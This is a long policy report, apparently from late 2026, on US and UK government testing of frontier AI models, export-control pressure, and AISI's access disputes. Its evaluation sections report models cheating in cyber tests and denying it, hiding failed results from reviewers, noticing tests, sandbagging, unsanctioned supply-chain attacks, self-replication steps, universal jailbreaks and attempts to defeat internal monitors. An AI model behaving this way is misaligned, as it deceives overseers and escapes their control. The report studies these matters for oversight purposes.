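Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the fullest case that the United States now licenses frontier models in practice. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he concedes that no single step created such a system. But he argues that the administration now makes the decisions a licensing authority would make: what standards a powerful model must meet, who gets early access and when it can be released to the public.

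OpenAI's experience supports him. It had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but on 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, it introduced the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the company had made it at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly. No order against OpenAI is known, and the company may simply have agreed with the officials' concerns, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

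Critics with quite different politics have described the government's approach as licensing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complained of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it the worst kind of licensing, because the government acted after release and without agreed thresholds for when a model is too dangerous. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, argues that federal purchasing can also impose the mandate that the order disclaims, since a company that wants to sell to the government has to accept its conditions.

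The administration describes its policy very differently. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) said the administration was working "hand-in-hand" with industry, in contrast to Biden's "top-down regulatory approach", and repeated that the order creates no licensing requirement. Some outside commentators also considered the order mild. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, took it as a sign that those who favour rapid AI development were still in charge. A second article in Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have required permits without a basis in statute, and that courts would quickly have blocked any attempt.

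These readings are fair to the order but do not account for the letter that followed. Kessler himself linked the two when a congressman asked him whether the government could make the next developer come forward. He replied that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the spread of a model whose developer stayed outside the order's framework, and that companies were now aware of this. Because Kessler administers the controls, his reply is strong evidence for Conner's view.

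Even so, "licensing" fits some of these events better than others. Anthropic needed nobody's permission to release Fable 5 on 9 June, so no general system of approval existed then. From 12 June it needed a licence to serve foreign users. OpenAI, by contrast, followed a request. The resulting arrangement is closer to a veto that the government may or may not use. For a developer this can be worse than a real licensing system, which would normally have published criteria, deadlines and a way to appeal. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute and grounded in technical facts. Conner likewise accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to provide a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and review by the courts.

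### What the government has not disclosed

On 4 August, officials showed the finished framework to a group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials would not release it to the public. Semafor's sources said officials still planned a public event to promote it. Some in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew little about.

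Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from people at the meetings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that a covered model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that the framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Models whose weights anyone can download were exempt, which is a large gap because a developer cannot add new filters to copies that other people run. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, officials told the companies that they were considering whether to include these models.

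The order also does not define "trusted partner", and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify. The question became urgent in September, when the White House asked developers to hold models back from British testers. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and one of the unknowns listed in Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) was whether the framework rules out sharing models with other governments.

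Without the framework's text, nobody outside the briefings can tell what a developer must do to satisfy the government, or whether the government treats competitors alike. Keeping the benchmarks secret is easier to defend, since a public list of hacking tests would help developers train their models to pass and might also help attackers. That reason does not apply to the rules on who gets access, for how long, and what happens after a bad result.

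### The same companies under a promise, an agreement and a threat

OpenAI and Anthropic took part at every stage, but the access they gave varied. The 2023 promises led to little documented sharing with the government. After signing the 2024 memoranda, both companies handed over unreleased models, and by 2025 they were providing versions without safeguards and details of how their defences worked. There was no known threat of export controls at the time. A signed agreement with a competent tester was enough to get deep technical access, at least from two companies that already said they wanted outside testing.

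The threat in 2026 gave the government influence over releases. Anthropic withdrew a product used by the public, and OpenAI delayed a planned launch. The published terms of the testing agreements could not have required either step. The threat may also have increased technical access, since Anthropic offered more afterwards, but by then the company had worked with officials on the new approach for ten weeks.

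The motives of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI are harder to determine. They signed in May 2026, after Mythos had alarmed Washington and before Trump issued his order. They may have valued CAISI's expertise after its first 40 evaluations, or they may have expected tougher rules and wanted to be on good terms with the government.

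## The United Kingdom: testing by invitation at the AI Security Institute

The US government could back its testing agreements with export controls and federal contracts. Britain has no such leverage over American companies, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) cannot legally demand a model from anyone. It still studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. Developers gave it access before release in only some of these cases, and it also studies models whose weights anyone can download.

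### A research body with no regulatory powers

The AI Security Institute calls itself a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology on its website. Responsibility for AI seems to have moved since then. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade jointly published a speech by the AI minister in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026).

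AISI has unusually direct links to the prime minister. In late 2025 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. A year later its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Developers that work with AISI therefore deal with people the prime minister listens to, which may be useful to them even when the tester has no powers.

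AISI does not seem to want such powers. In October 2026 it said that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers and would instead contribute to an industry-wide effort on technical standards. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee point out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the government and a company disagree about safety.

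The government narrowed AISI's remit in February 2025, when it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, told Fortune (2025) that ministers appeared to be dropping bias and discrimination as a priority. The Trends Report supports his view, since it has no results on either. AISI kept some work on wider social effects, such as how well chatbots persuade people and how many users rely on them for emotional support.

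### How it got through the door

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had begun testing unreleased models by February 2024, according to *Updates on AISI's work*, a running list of its publications. That April it agreed with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them. The two then produced the joint reports of late 2024.

The companies say they cooperate because of AISI's expertise. Anthropic pointed to governments' knowledge of cyber security, intelligence analysis and threat modelling (working out who might attack a system and how). Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the expertise needed for national security testing as "uniquely held" by institutions like AISI and CAISI and the agencies they work with. These statements are weak evidence, because companies have good reason to be polite about governments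 in public. The depth of access they gave AISI in 2025 is better evidence, because sharing unreleased safeguards takes staff time and creates a security risk.

### What the developers have agreed to

The government's broadest published agreement, signed in December 2025, is with Google DeepMind. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) runs for 36 months and promises AISI "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models, along with information about their capabilities and about signs that AI progress is speeding up. It does not define "priority", set a date for access relative to a model's release, or mention versions without safeguards. The memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding. As with the Seoul commitments, the party to it is the American parent, Google LLC, not the London subsidiary.

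The same memorandum covers more than security. The company and the government would explore a "Gemini for Government" offer, and Google DeepMind would try to develop a version of its Gemini model for England's national curriculum. AISI may therefore be testing the models of a company that also sells to the government. The two sides addressed this with a clause stating that the memorandum gives Google no advantage or disadvantage in competitions for public contracts.

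AISI and Google DeepMind signed a separate research agreement. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists shared data and ideas, joint publications, and two initial topics: how to monitor a model's written reasoning and how AI affects the economy. Isaac and Larter (2025), giving the company's side in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, describe the work as foundational research. The agreement builds on the existing testing of Google's models under voluntary agreements.

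Microsoft announced agreements with AISI and CAISI in May 2026. Its announcement begins by mentioning tests of Microsoft's frontier models, but the passage on Britain describes research into methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and into how chatbots interact with people in sensitive situations. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* covers the same topics. Neither announcement specifies which models AISI will get, how long before launch it will get them, or who decides what to publish.

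These documents commit the companies to a relationship with AISI. For each test, the company and AISI presumably have to settle the terms that determine its quality, such as its length and the model versions supplied.

### Cyber security

AISI sorts its hacking tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. An apprentice has one to three years in the field, a practitioner three to ten, and an expert at least ten. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks. By late 2025 they completed about half, and that year AISI tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task.

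AISI also measures the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time, with length defined as how long a human expert would take. That length rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025, doubling at least every eight months. The human times are experts' estimates, so the trend is more reliable than any single figure. In May 2026 AISI reported that the length was doubling every few months and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

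Results also depend on how much work testers do. AISI spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions it gave one leading model, and the model's score on a set of development tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. Testers who have an unreleased model for less than a week, as AISI did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, don't have time to make such improvements.

AISI uses cyber ranges, which are networks of computers set up as targets, to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack, since single tasks do not show this. The Trends Report says that models increasingly completed the easiest of the first three stages of a nine-stage range but usually failed the next two. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges with advice from the National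 Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency.

The hardest of these is Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no way in planted by its designers. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that these two OpenAI models broke through in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

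Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. It also lists reasons for caution: no security team was watching the simulated network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. The test therefore didn't measure what a customer could do with the public product, or how well the model would perform against defenders who respond. The difference between the models' results is more reliable, provided the error helped all of them equally.

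Some scores may also be too high because models cheat. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) adds that AISI tested five frontier models for cheating and that most would not admit to it when asked. A model that uses a forbidden shortcut shows some skill, but not the skill the task was meant to measure. Testers have to read the record of what the model did, and AISI has released software to help.

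AISI can test models with public weights without an invitation. In July 2026 it found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If a closed model has a dangerous ability, defenders may therefore have only about half a year to prepare before a similar ability is available without the developer's safeguards.

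### Chemistry and biology

The simplest tests in this area are two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models began outscoring the biologists in early 2024. By late 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher than the experts, or about 61% of the available marks.

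Models' lead over experts is wider on troubleshooting questions, which describe an experiment that has gone wrong. On the biology version, experts scored 44% and the best models a little over 80%. Experts did better on questions that included a photograph, for example of colonies in a petri dish, until models passed them in mid-2025.

For longer tasks, the model writes a full laboratory protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Other language models score it out of ten, and a score below five means an essential component is missing. AISI had some protocols carried out in a laboratory to check that the scores were valid. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024.

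These tests compare a model with an expert. A government mainly needs to know how much the model would help someone who is not an expert. AISI tested this by asking people without a scientific background to write a protocol for viral recovery, a procedure in virology. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with a frontier model as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The difference in success rates would be a smaller multiple. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 54% of the AI group would have, which is 2.7 times the rate.

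Having a feasible protocol does not guarantee a successful experiment. AISI says that in its internal studies novices have succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help, and those who used the model more did better. Heavier users may also have been more persistent, so the second finding is weak evidence about the model itself. AISI also found that in 2025 models could retrieve the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA used in genetic engineering, but struggled to put the design together from start to finish.

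In October 2026 AISI published two studies on specialised biological models. One found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open protein models was an effective safeguard, though further training might undo it. The other tested whether coding agents could rebuild restricted biological tools from published descriptions. If they can, limiting access to the tools will be less effective. Neither study included new comparisons with human experts, so the best public figures on those are a year old, which is a long time given how quickly AI is changing.

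### Safeguards

AISI measures how long a skilled attacker needs to get past a model's safeguards. Its specialists pose as malicious users and look for a universal jailbreak. By the end of 2025 they had found at least one in every system they had tested, and the answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

The most widely quoted figure compares attempts to get two leading systems, released six months apart, to answer requests about biological misuse. Breaking the first system's safeguards took ten minutes, using a flaw that was already public. Breaking the second's took more than seven hours, about 40 times the effort, and required a new attack. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, ministers presented this as an improvement "between model generations". The comparison is too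 narrow to support that claim, because it covers only two unnamed systems and the best-defended category of request. AISI itself stressed that progress was uneven. Some recent systems were still vulnerable to basic, publicly available jailbreaks, and attacks on subjects other than biology were often much easier.

Using data from a public hacking competition, AISI found that models' general ability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). Resistance depended most on how much work the developer had put into defence, so buyers cannot assume that a more capable model is safer.

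In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Since software can now do part of the work, the number of hours experts need to find a jailbreak may become a less useful measure of a system's defences.

### Loss of human control

AISI also tests abilities that a model would need to escape human control, such as copying itself to other computers. Its RepliBench tests break this into steps, including buying computing power and passing the identity checks that financial services require. In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time on the 11 tests that AISI tracks. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install themselves on the new machines and stay there.

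These results have no expert score for comparison. The nearest human comparison comes from AISI's software tasks. In late 2023, models completed almost none of the tasks that take a person an hour, but in mid-2025 they completed more than 40% of them. RepliBench tasks are simplified, and a real attempt at self-replication would require a model to complete every step in sequence without anyone noticing.

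A second concern is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, because it would undermine every other result in the section. AISI confirmed that models can sandbag when told to. It then used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of its own past tests and found no model reasoning about whether to underperform. A few models did notice that they were being evaluated and behaved differently. The monitor could read only what the models wrote, so it could have missed a model that sandbagged without writing about it.

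In December 2025 the government reported that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour, but this is no longer true. On 28 September 2026 AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. In October it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued such an attack during the real incident that summer. Testers have moved from asking whether a model could misbehave on request towards asking how often it does so unprompted.

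AISI has begun to examine the safeguards developers use inside their own companies. In July 2026 it described early attempts to defeat the internal monitors that frontier companies use. Customers never see these monitors, so AISI could not have tested them from the outside.

### The safeguards work of 2025

AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 is the best-documented case of the institute changing a product. Both companies gave it unprotected models and unreleased safeguards. Anthropic also shared its reports on known vulnerabilities and its detailed content rules, including specific prohibited requests, so that testers would not have to search blindly. OpenAI switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, because testers would otherwise have kept losing their accounts before finishing an attack.

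As the rounds of attack and repair went on, OpenAI built special configurations to follow up particular results. Anthropic was in daily contact with the testers during critical periods. The companies described these weaknesses and repairs, among others:

| Developer | Weakness | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Universal jailbreaks against the models that monitor conversations | Engineers measured the monitors against these attacks and strengthened them |
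| OpenAI | Product settings that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation | Changes to the product's configuration |
| Anthropic | Early filters that testers could mislead | Patches |
| Anthropic | Harmful exchanges that the filters did not recognise in disguised form | Better detection and, after one finding, a redesign of the safeguards |
| Anthropic | A universal jailbreak that the testers' automated system had refined | Still in progress in September 2025 |

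Some of these flaws would have been hard to find from inside the company. OpenAI singled out the tests of the whole product, which exposed gaps between components. Engineers who each look after one filter can easily miss such gaps.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement was due to AISI. Anthropic described AISI's and CAISI's findings together, without saying which body found what. NIST credited the improvements to CAISI's research, in partnership with AISI. OpenAI attributed the biological work to AISI, but it also mentioned more than 5,000 hours of testing in three other campaigns and work by other outside partners. According to OpenAI, the only public source for this, AISI concluded that the company's safeguards had become substantially stronger. AISI's own note confirms the access but does not include that conclusion.

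### Has testing changed a release?

AISI has clearly changed the safeguards that some models were released with. Anthropic had AISI evaluate several versions of its filters on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment, and OpenAI made repairs in the months before it launched ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of dozens of vulnerabilities comes from the science department's annual report for 2025–26, so AISI's record probably includes many more cases than the two companies chose to describe.

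Neither company mentions postponing a launch because of what AISI found. OpenAI said it had deliberately avoided tying the work to any single launch. Anthropic's testers found weaknesses after deployment as well as before. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) gives no example of a deployment decision that AISI's findings changed.

This could mean that AISI has never delayed a release, or that it has and nobody has said so. A developer that held a model back for two weeks to fix a flaw would have little reason to announce it, and AISI would risk its relationship with the developer by doing so. For the same reason, outsiders cannot tell how many of the dozens of vulnerabilities the companies repaired, how many they judged acceptable, or whether any company ever released a model against AISI's advice. MPs asked in 2024 whether developers had refused to make changes,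 and the published results still do not show whether any had.

### Independence from the companies it tests

AISI depends on the goodwill of the companies whose models it tests. A developer that dislikes one report can send its next model late or withhold it. Critics can reasonably suspect that AISI softens its findings to avoid losing timely access.

The research agreement with Google DeepMind raised the same worry. Fortune's Kahn (2025), in *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government*, asked the company whether AISI could stay objective about a partner's models. William Isaac, a principal scientist at Google DeepMind, did not answer directly. He said the research was "a separate kind of relationship", that no money changed hands, and that the researchers would publish their results. His reply addresses payment, the crudest form of the problem, but not the ordinary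 reluctance to embarrass people one works with every week.

AISI's publications are the best reply to the charge. A developer may not much mind a report that its model is exceptionally good at hacking, because the report advertises the model's ability. Reports of weak safeguards or bad behaviour are a better test of independence, because no company wants them, and AISI has published several. It announced that it had broken the safeguards of every system it had tested, and that models cheated throughout its cyber evaluations. Its finding about GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks named both the model and the company. AISI published that finding three days after *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute might lose access to the two companies' new models. An institute that trimmed its findings to please developers would surely have waited to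 publish it.

The charge is stronger for comparisons between companies. AISI knows which recent systems were vulnerable to publicly available jailbreaks, but it didn't name any models or companies in the Trends Report. Naming a product with an unfixed flaw would point attackers to it, which is a good reason to withhold the name. That reason no longer applies once the developer has fixed the flaw or withdrawn the model. A hospital or bank choosing between AI suppliers would want to know which ones had weak safeguards, and the developers with the worst results benefit most from not being named.

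Neither the memorandum with Google DeepMind nor the announcements about Microsoft set terms for publishing test results, so it is unclear whether developers have any say in what AISI publishes, such as by asking it to delay or reword a finding. AISI has published bad news about the industry, and sometimes about a named model, but outsiders cannot tell from this how much it has withheld.

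## The 2026 dispute over British access to American models

In early August 2026 Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told Reuters that AISI had early access to almost every frontier model from a Western company, and that only the United States could match this. Within two months Anthropic had released a model without showing it to AISI, and the White House had reportedly asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had examined them.

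### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released its new model on 1 September in two forms. The public version, Claude Fable 5.1, had extra safeguards in biology and cyber security. Claude Mythos 5.1 was the same model with looser safeguards in those fields, and only vetted users could access it directly, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic rated both as better at hacking than any of its earlier releases.

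AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before the launch. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit it, although similar organisations in the United States had received access (Kelly, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, 2026). Anthropic had never bypassed AISI before, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). The company did use an outside tester, the American non-profit METR, whose findings on the model's ability to speed up AI research agreed with Anthropic's.

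Anthropic's announcement described Mythos 5.1 as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said the company was coordinating with the US government to reach more partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible. This suggests that officials had a say in who got the model, but not that they had forbidden a British test. In August CNBC had reported, citing two unnamed people, that the administration was already choosing who could join the restricted programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House called participation voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. Anthropic may therefore have been following the administration's wishes from the start, though nobody has said so on the record.

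### The White House request and its reversal

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a senior administration official told Politico that Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models. The official also said that the developers were "American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

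The security argument has some force, because defenders have a reason to patch their systems before more people can use a model that finds software flaws. The claim about long-standing policy is harder to reconcile with the fact that AISI had helped to attack Fable 5's safeguards before that model's launch in June. Either American agencies had always tested models first but had previously finished in time for AISI to test before release, or the policy was newer than the official implied.

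Most of this account comes from anonymous sources. A British official, also speaking anonymously, confirmed the Politico report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic declined to discuss the matter with Politico, OpenAI declined to discuss it with Bloomberg, and the White House did not reply to either outlet. Two parts of the account come from named sources. Anthropic published its statement about American organisations, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that the institute lacked access to the company's model.

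There is even less evidence for the reversal. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request and that developers could again give AISI their models before release. Reuters repeated the story in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), published in The Straits Times, but got no immediate response from representatives of Trump, OpenAI or Anthropic. Reuters treated the change as a sign of a softer attitude to international safety work and gave no reason for the reversal. Two days before the Telegraph's report, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

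Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the loss of access lasted 17 days, which matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The actual interruption may have been longer, since 40 days passed between the release of Mythos 5.1 and the reported reversal.

### What AISI missed and what it saw

On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly linked these models to the White House request and counted Opus 5.5 as the second model that Anthropic had withheld that month. Neither company confirmed this. The models were already out when Politico's story appeared, so if the request covered them, officials must have made it before the story.

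AISI did get access to at least one new American model that month, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The institute said in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published on 28 September, that it had tested the model before public release with the filters against cyber misuse switched off. It may have done this work before the White House intervened, so the test doesn't prove that OpenAI ignored the request.

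| Model | AISI's access | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | None before release | AISI's director acknowledged the lack of access |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reportedly none before release | Press reports, which Anthropic has not confirmed |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Reportedly none before release | Press reports, which OpenAI has not confirmed |
| GPT-6 Astra | Before release, with cyber filters off | AISI's own report |
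| GPT-6.2 Astra | By late November, with cyber safeguards off | AISI's own report, which leaves open whether testing began before release |

AISI could presumably use the public versions of the models it missed once they launched, like any customer. Testing Fable 5.1 would have given it some information about Mythos 5.1, since the two share a model, but Fable's safeguards would have hidden much of the hacking ability that AISI wanted to measure. It is not clear whether AISI later received Mythos 5.1 itself.

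The best evidence that deeper access resumed comes from the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), because OpenAI's customers cannot switch off a model's safeguards. It is less clear what Anthropic has shared since October. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and organisations working on cyber security or biomedical research can apply for it through verification programmes it had recently expanded. This arrangement is more open than the one for Mythos 5.1, but it gives organisations access only after release.

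AISI's access to American models seems to have followed changes in the US government's position, while the institute's expertise stayed the same from August through October. That expertise may explain why developers first gave AISI access, but it didn't protect the institute once the US government objected.

### Ministers keep their options open

Britain was already debating regulation when the dispute began. Days before Narayan's interview in August, OpenAI revealed that one of its agents had gone rogue, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during tests. Narayan defended voluntary testing by pointing to the access it had secured. He told Sandle that he would look at regulation if it began to seem a better way to protect the public, and that he did not want to obsess over the mechanism.

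He kept to this position in September. On the 23rd, a day before Politico's story, Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, that the full range of interventions was still under consideration. He also denied having written to cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before. Five days later, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI* (Stan, 2026) reported his view that testing was not enough and that countries had to build up their defences. That is sound advice whether or not AISI has early access to models, though early access would help a country know what to prepare for.

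The government had not settled on a policy by October. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described ministers as struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. By early December, the government had decided to seek an international agreement before introducing dedicated legislation at home, despite pressure in Parliament for stronger oversight, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026).

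### The letter of 29 November and the Manchester Compact

AISI's directors gave the prime minister, Andy Burnham, a much starker warning than his AI minister had given in public. In a four-page letter dated 29 November, de Zoete and Burnikell told him that nobody knows how to ensure a model consistently does what its developers intend. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their reference to "significant limitations" in current safety methods. They also saw no reliable evidence that those methods would work on more capable systems.

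*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives more of the letter's reasoning. AI companies increasingly use AI to build new models. Anthropic, for example, reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. As people do less of the work, development may speed up while developers become less able to monitor the systems doing it. De Zoete and Burnikell thought capabilities could outpace human control on the current course, but stressed that they were highly uncertain.

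The letter also drew on AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, in which the model hid failed results from reviewers and, in 85% of runs, suspected that it was being tested. A law requiring tests cannot ensure that a model behaves during them as it would when unobserved.

Burnham had AISI publish the letter on 30 November, the day he appeared before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He had said in September that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to broker a global agreement on AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, noted that he was presenting Britain as an honest broker. He now named the proposed agreement the Manchester Compact and gave it four "guardrails", which appear in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

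- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He did not announce a duty to submit models. He also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and promised that the institute would publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

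The guardrail on independent checks is the one most relevant to the September dispute, but it would not have settled the dispute because it does not specify who the experts are or which country they work for. Anthropic could argue that METR's work on Mythos 5.1 already met the standard, and the White House could say the same of a review by American agencies. To protect AISI's access, the compact would also need a promise that no government will stop its companies from showing models to an ally's testers.

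Such a promise would not mean much unless the United States accepted it, and American agreement may be hard to get. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico story, lists American reservations among the obstacles, along with China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable.

### Should developers have to submit their models?

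The case for a statutory duty starts from September, when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 without breaking any British rule or owing anyone in Britain an explanation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think developers' goodwill is no longer certain, and they note that only legislation could give AISI the power to compel access. A statute could also specify terms that the published agreements leave vague, such as how many days testers get, whether they receive a version without safeguards, and whether a restricted release counts as a release. It would also bind every developer equally, whereas now a company that gives AISI three weeks with a model may lose ground to a rival that gives it none.

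Opponents of a legal duty can point to what the voluntary system has delivered, above all the deep access of 2025. A company compelled by law might hand over only what the law lists. AISI itself is not asking for such a duty. Britain has also favoured light regulation because it sees AI as a source of growth, and companies could respond to a burdensome duty by launching later in Britain or not at all.

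A law can define the models it covers by their abilities, so that it doesn't need rewriting for each release. Mythos 5.2 came out ten weeks after Mythos 5.1, and no British bill could keep pace with that. But ministers made the same argument in December 2023, and a bill begun then could have been in force well before this dispute.

The worry that developers would comply grudgingly is more serious, but it is a reason not to rely on compulsion alone. Parliament could require a minimum, such as access to an unprotected version of a model for a set number of days, and leave deeper cooperation to agreements like those AISI already has. Developers would still have a reason to go beyond the minimum if AISI kept finding flaws they had missed.

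Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make AISI less dependent on early access. They want it to support Britain's AI assurance industry, which tests and certifies AI systems, and to lead research on ways to verify what AI systems and agents have done. Several other national institutes, including the American one, already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. This work is a good use of AISI's staff, and Washington could not easily stop it. But it would not allow Britain to find out what the next model like Mythos can do before that model is in use.

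### A British law against an American request

A British statute might well have helped in September. The White House is only known to have made a request, which the companies could decline, and a legal duty in Britain would have given OpenAI and Anthropic a respectable reason to refuse. Without that duty, refusing would have meant voluntarily siding with Britain, three months after the US government had used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline.

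A duty that applied only to products launched in Britain would have missed Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had limited it to American organisations. Parliament could have avoided this by applying the duty to the underlying model. Anthropic would then have had to submit the model behind Fable 5.1, without Fable's safeguards, before offering Fable to British customers. The ordinary commercial models released on 22 September would have been easier to cover.

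Even a well-drafted British law might not have ensured that AISI tested a model before its first release anywhere in the world. Suppose Britain required 20 working days of testing before a British launch. A developer could wait for the American review, launch in the United States, and only then give the model to AISI. British customers would get the product about a month late. Attackers with American accounts would have had it throughout that month, and AISI would have lost its chance to influence the safeguards before the first release.

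A binding American order would be much harder to overcome. The June controls applied to every foreign national, including AISI's British staff. If Washington had issued a similar order in September, a developer that obeyed British law would have broken American law. Britain could have fined the company or banned its products, though a ban would have done some harm to the British hospitals and businesses that use them. But the commerce secretary had threatened criminal penalties in June, and executives who live in the United States would surely have worried more about those.

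## The European Union: a legal right to inspect and a negotiated look at Mythos 5

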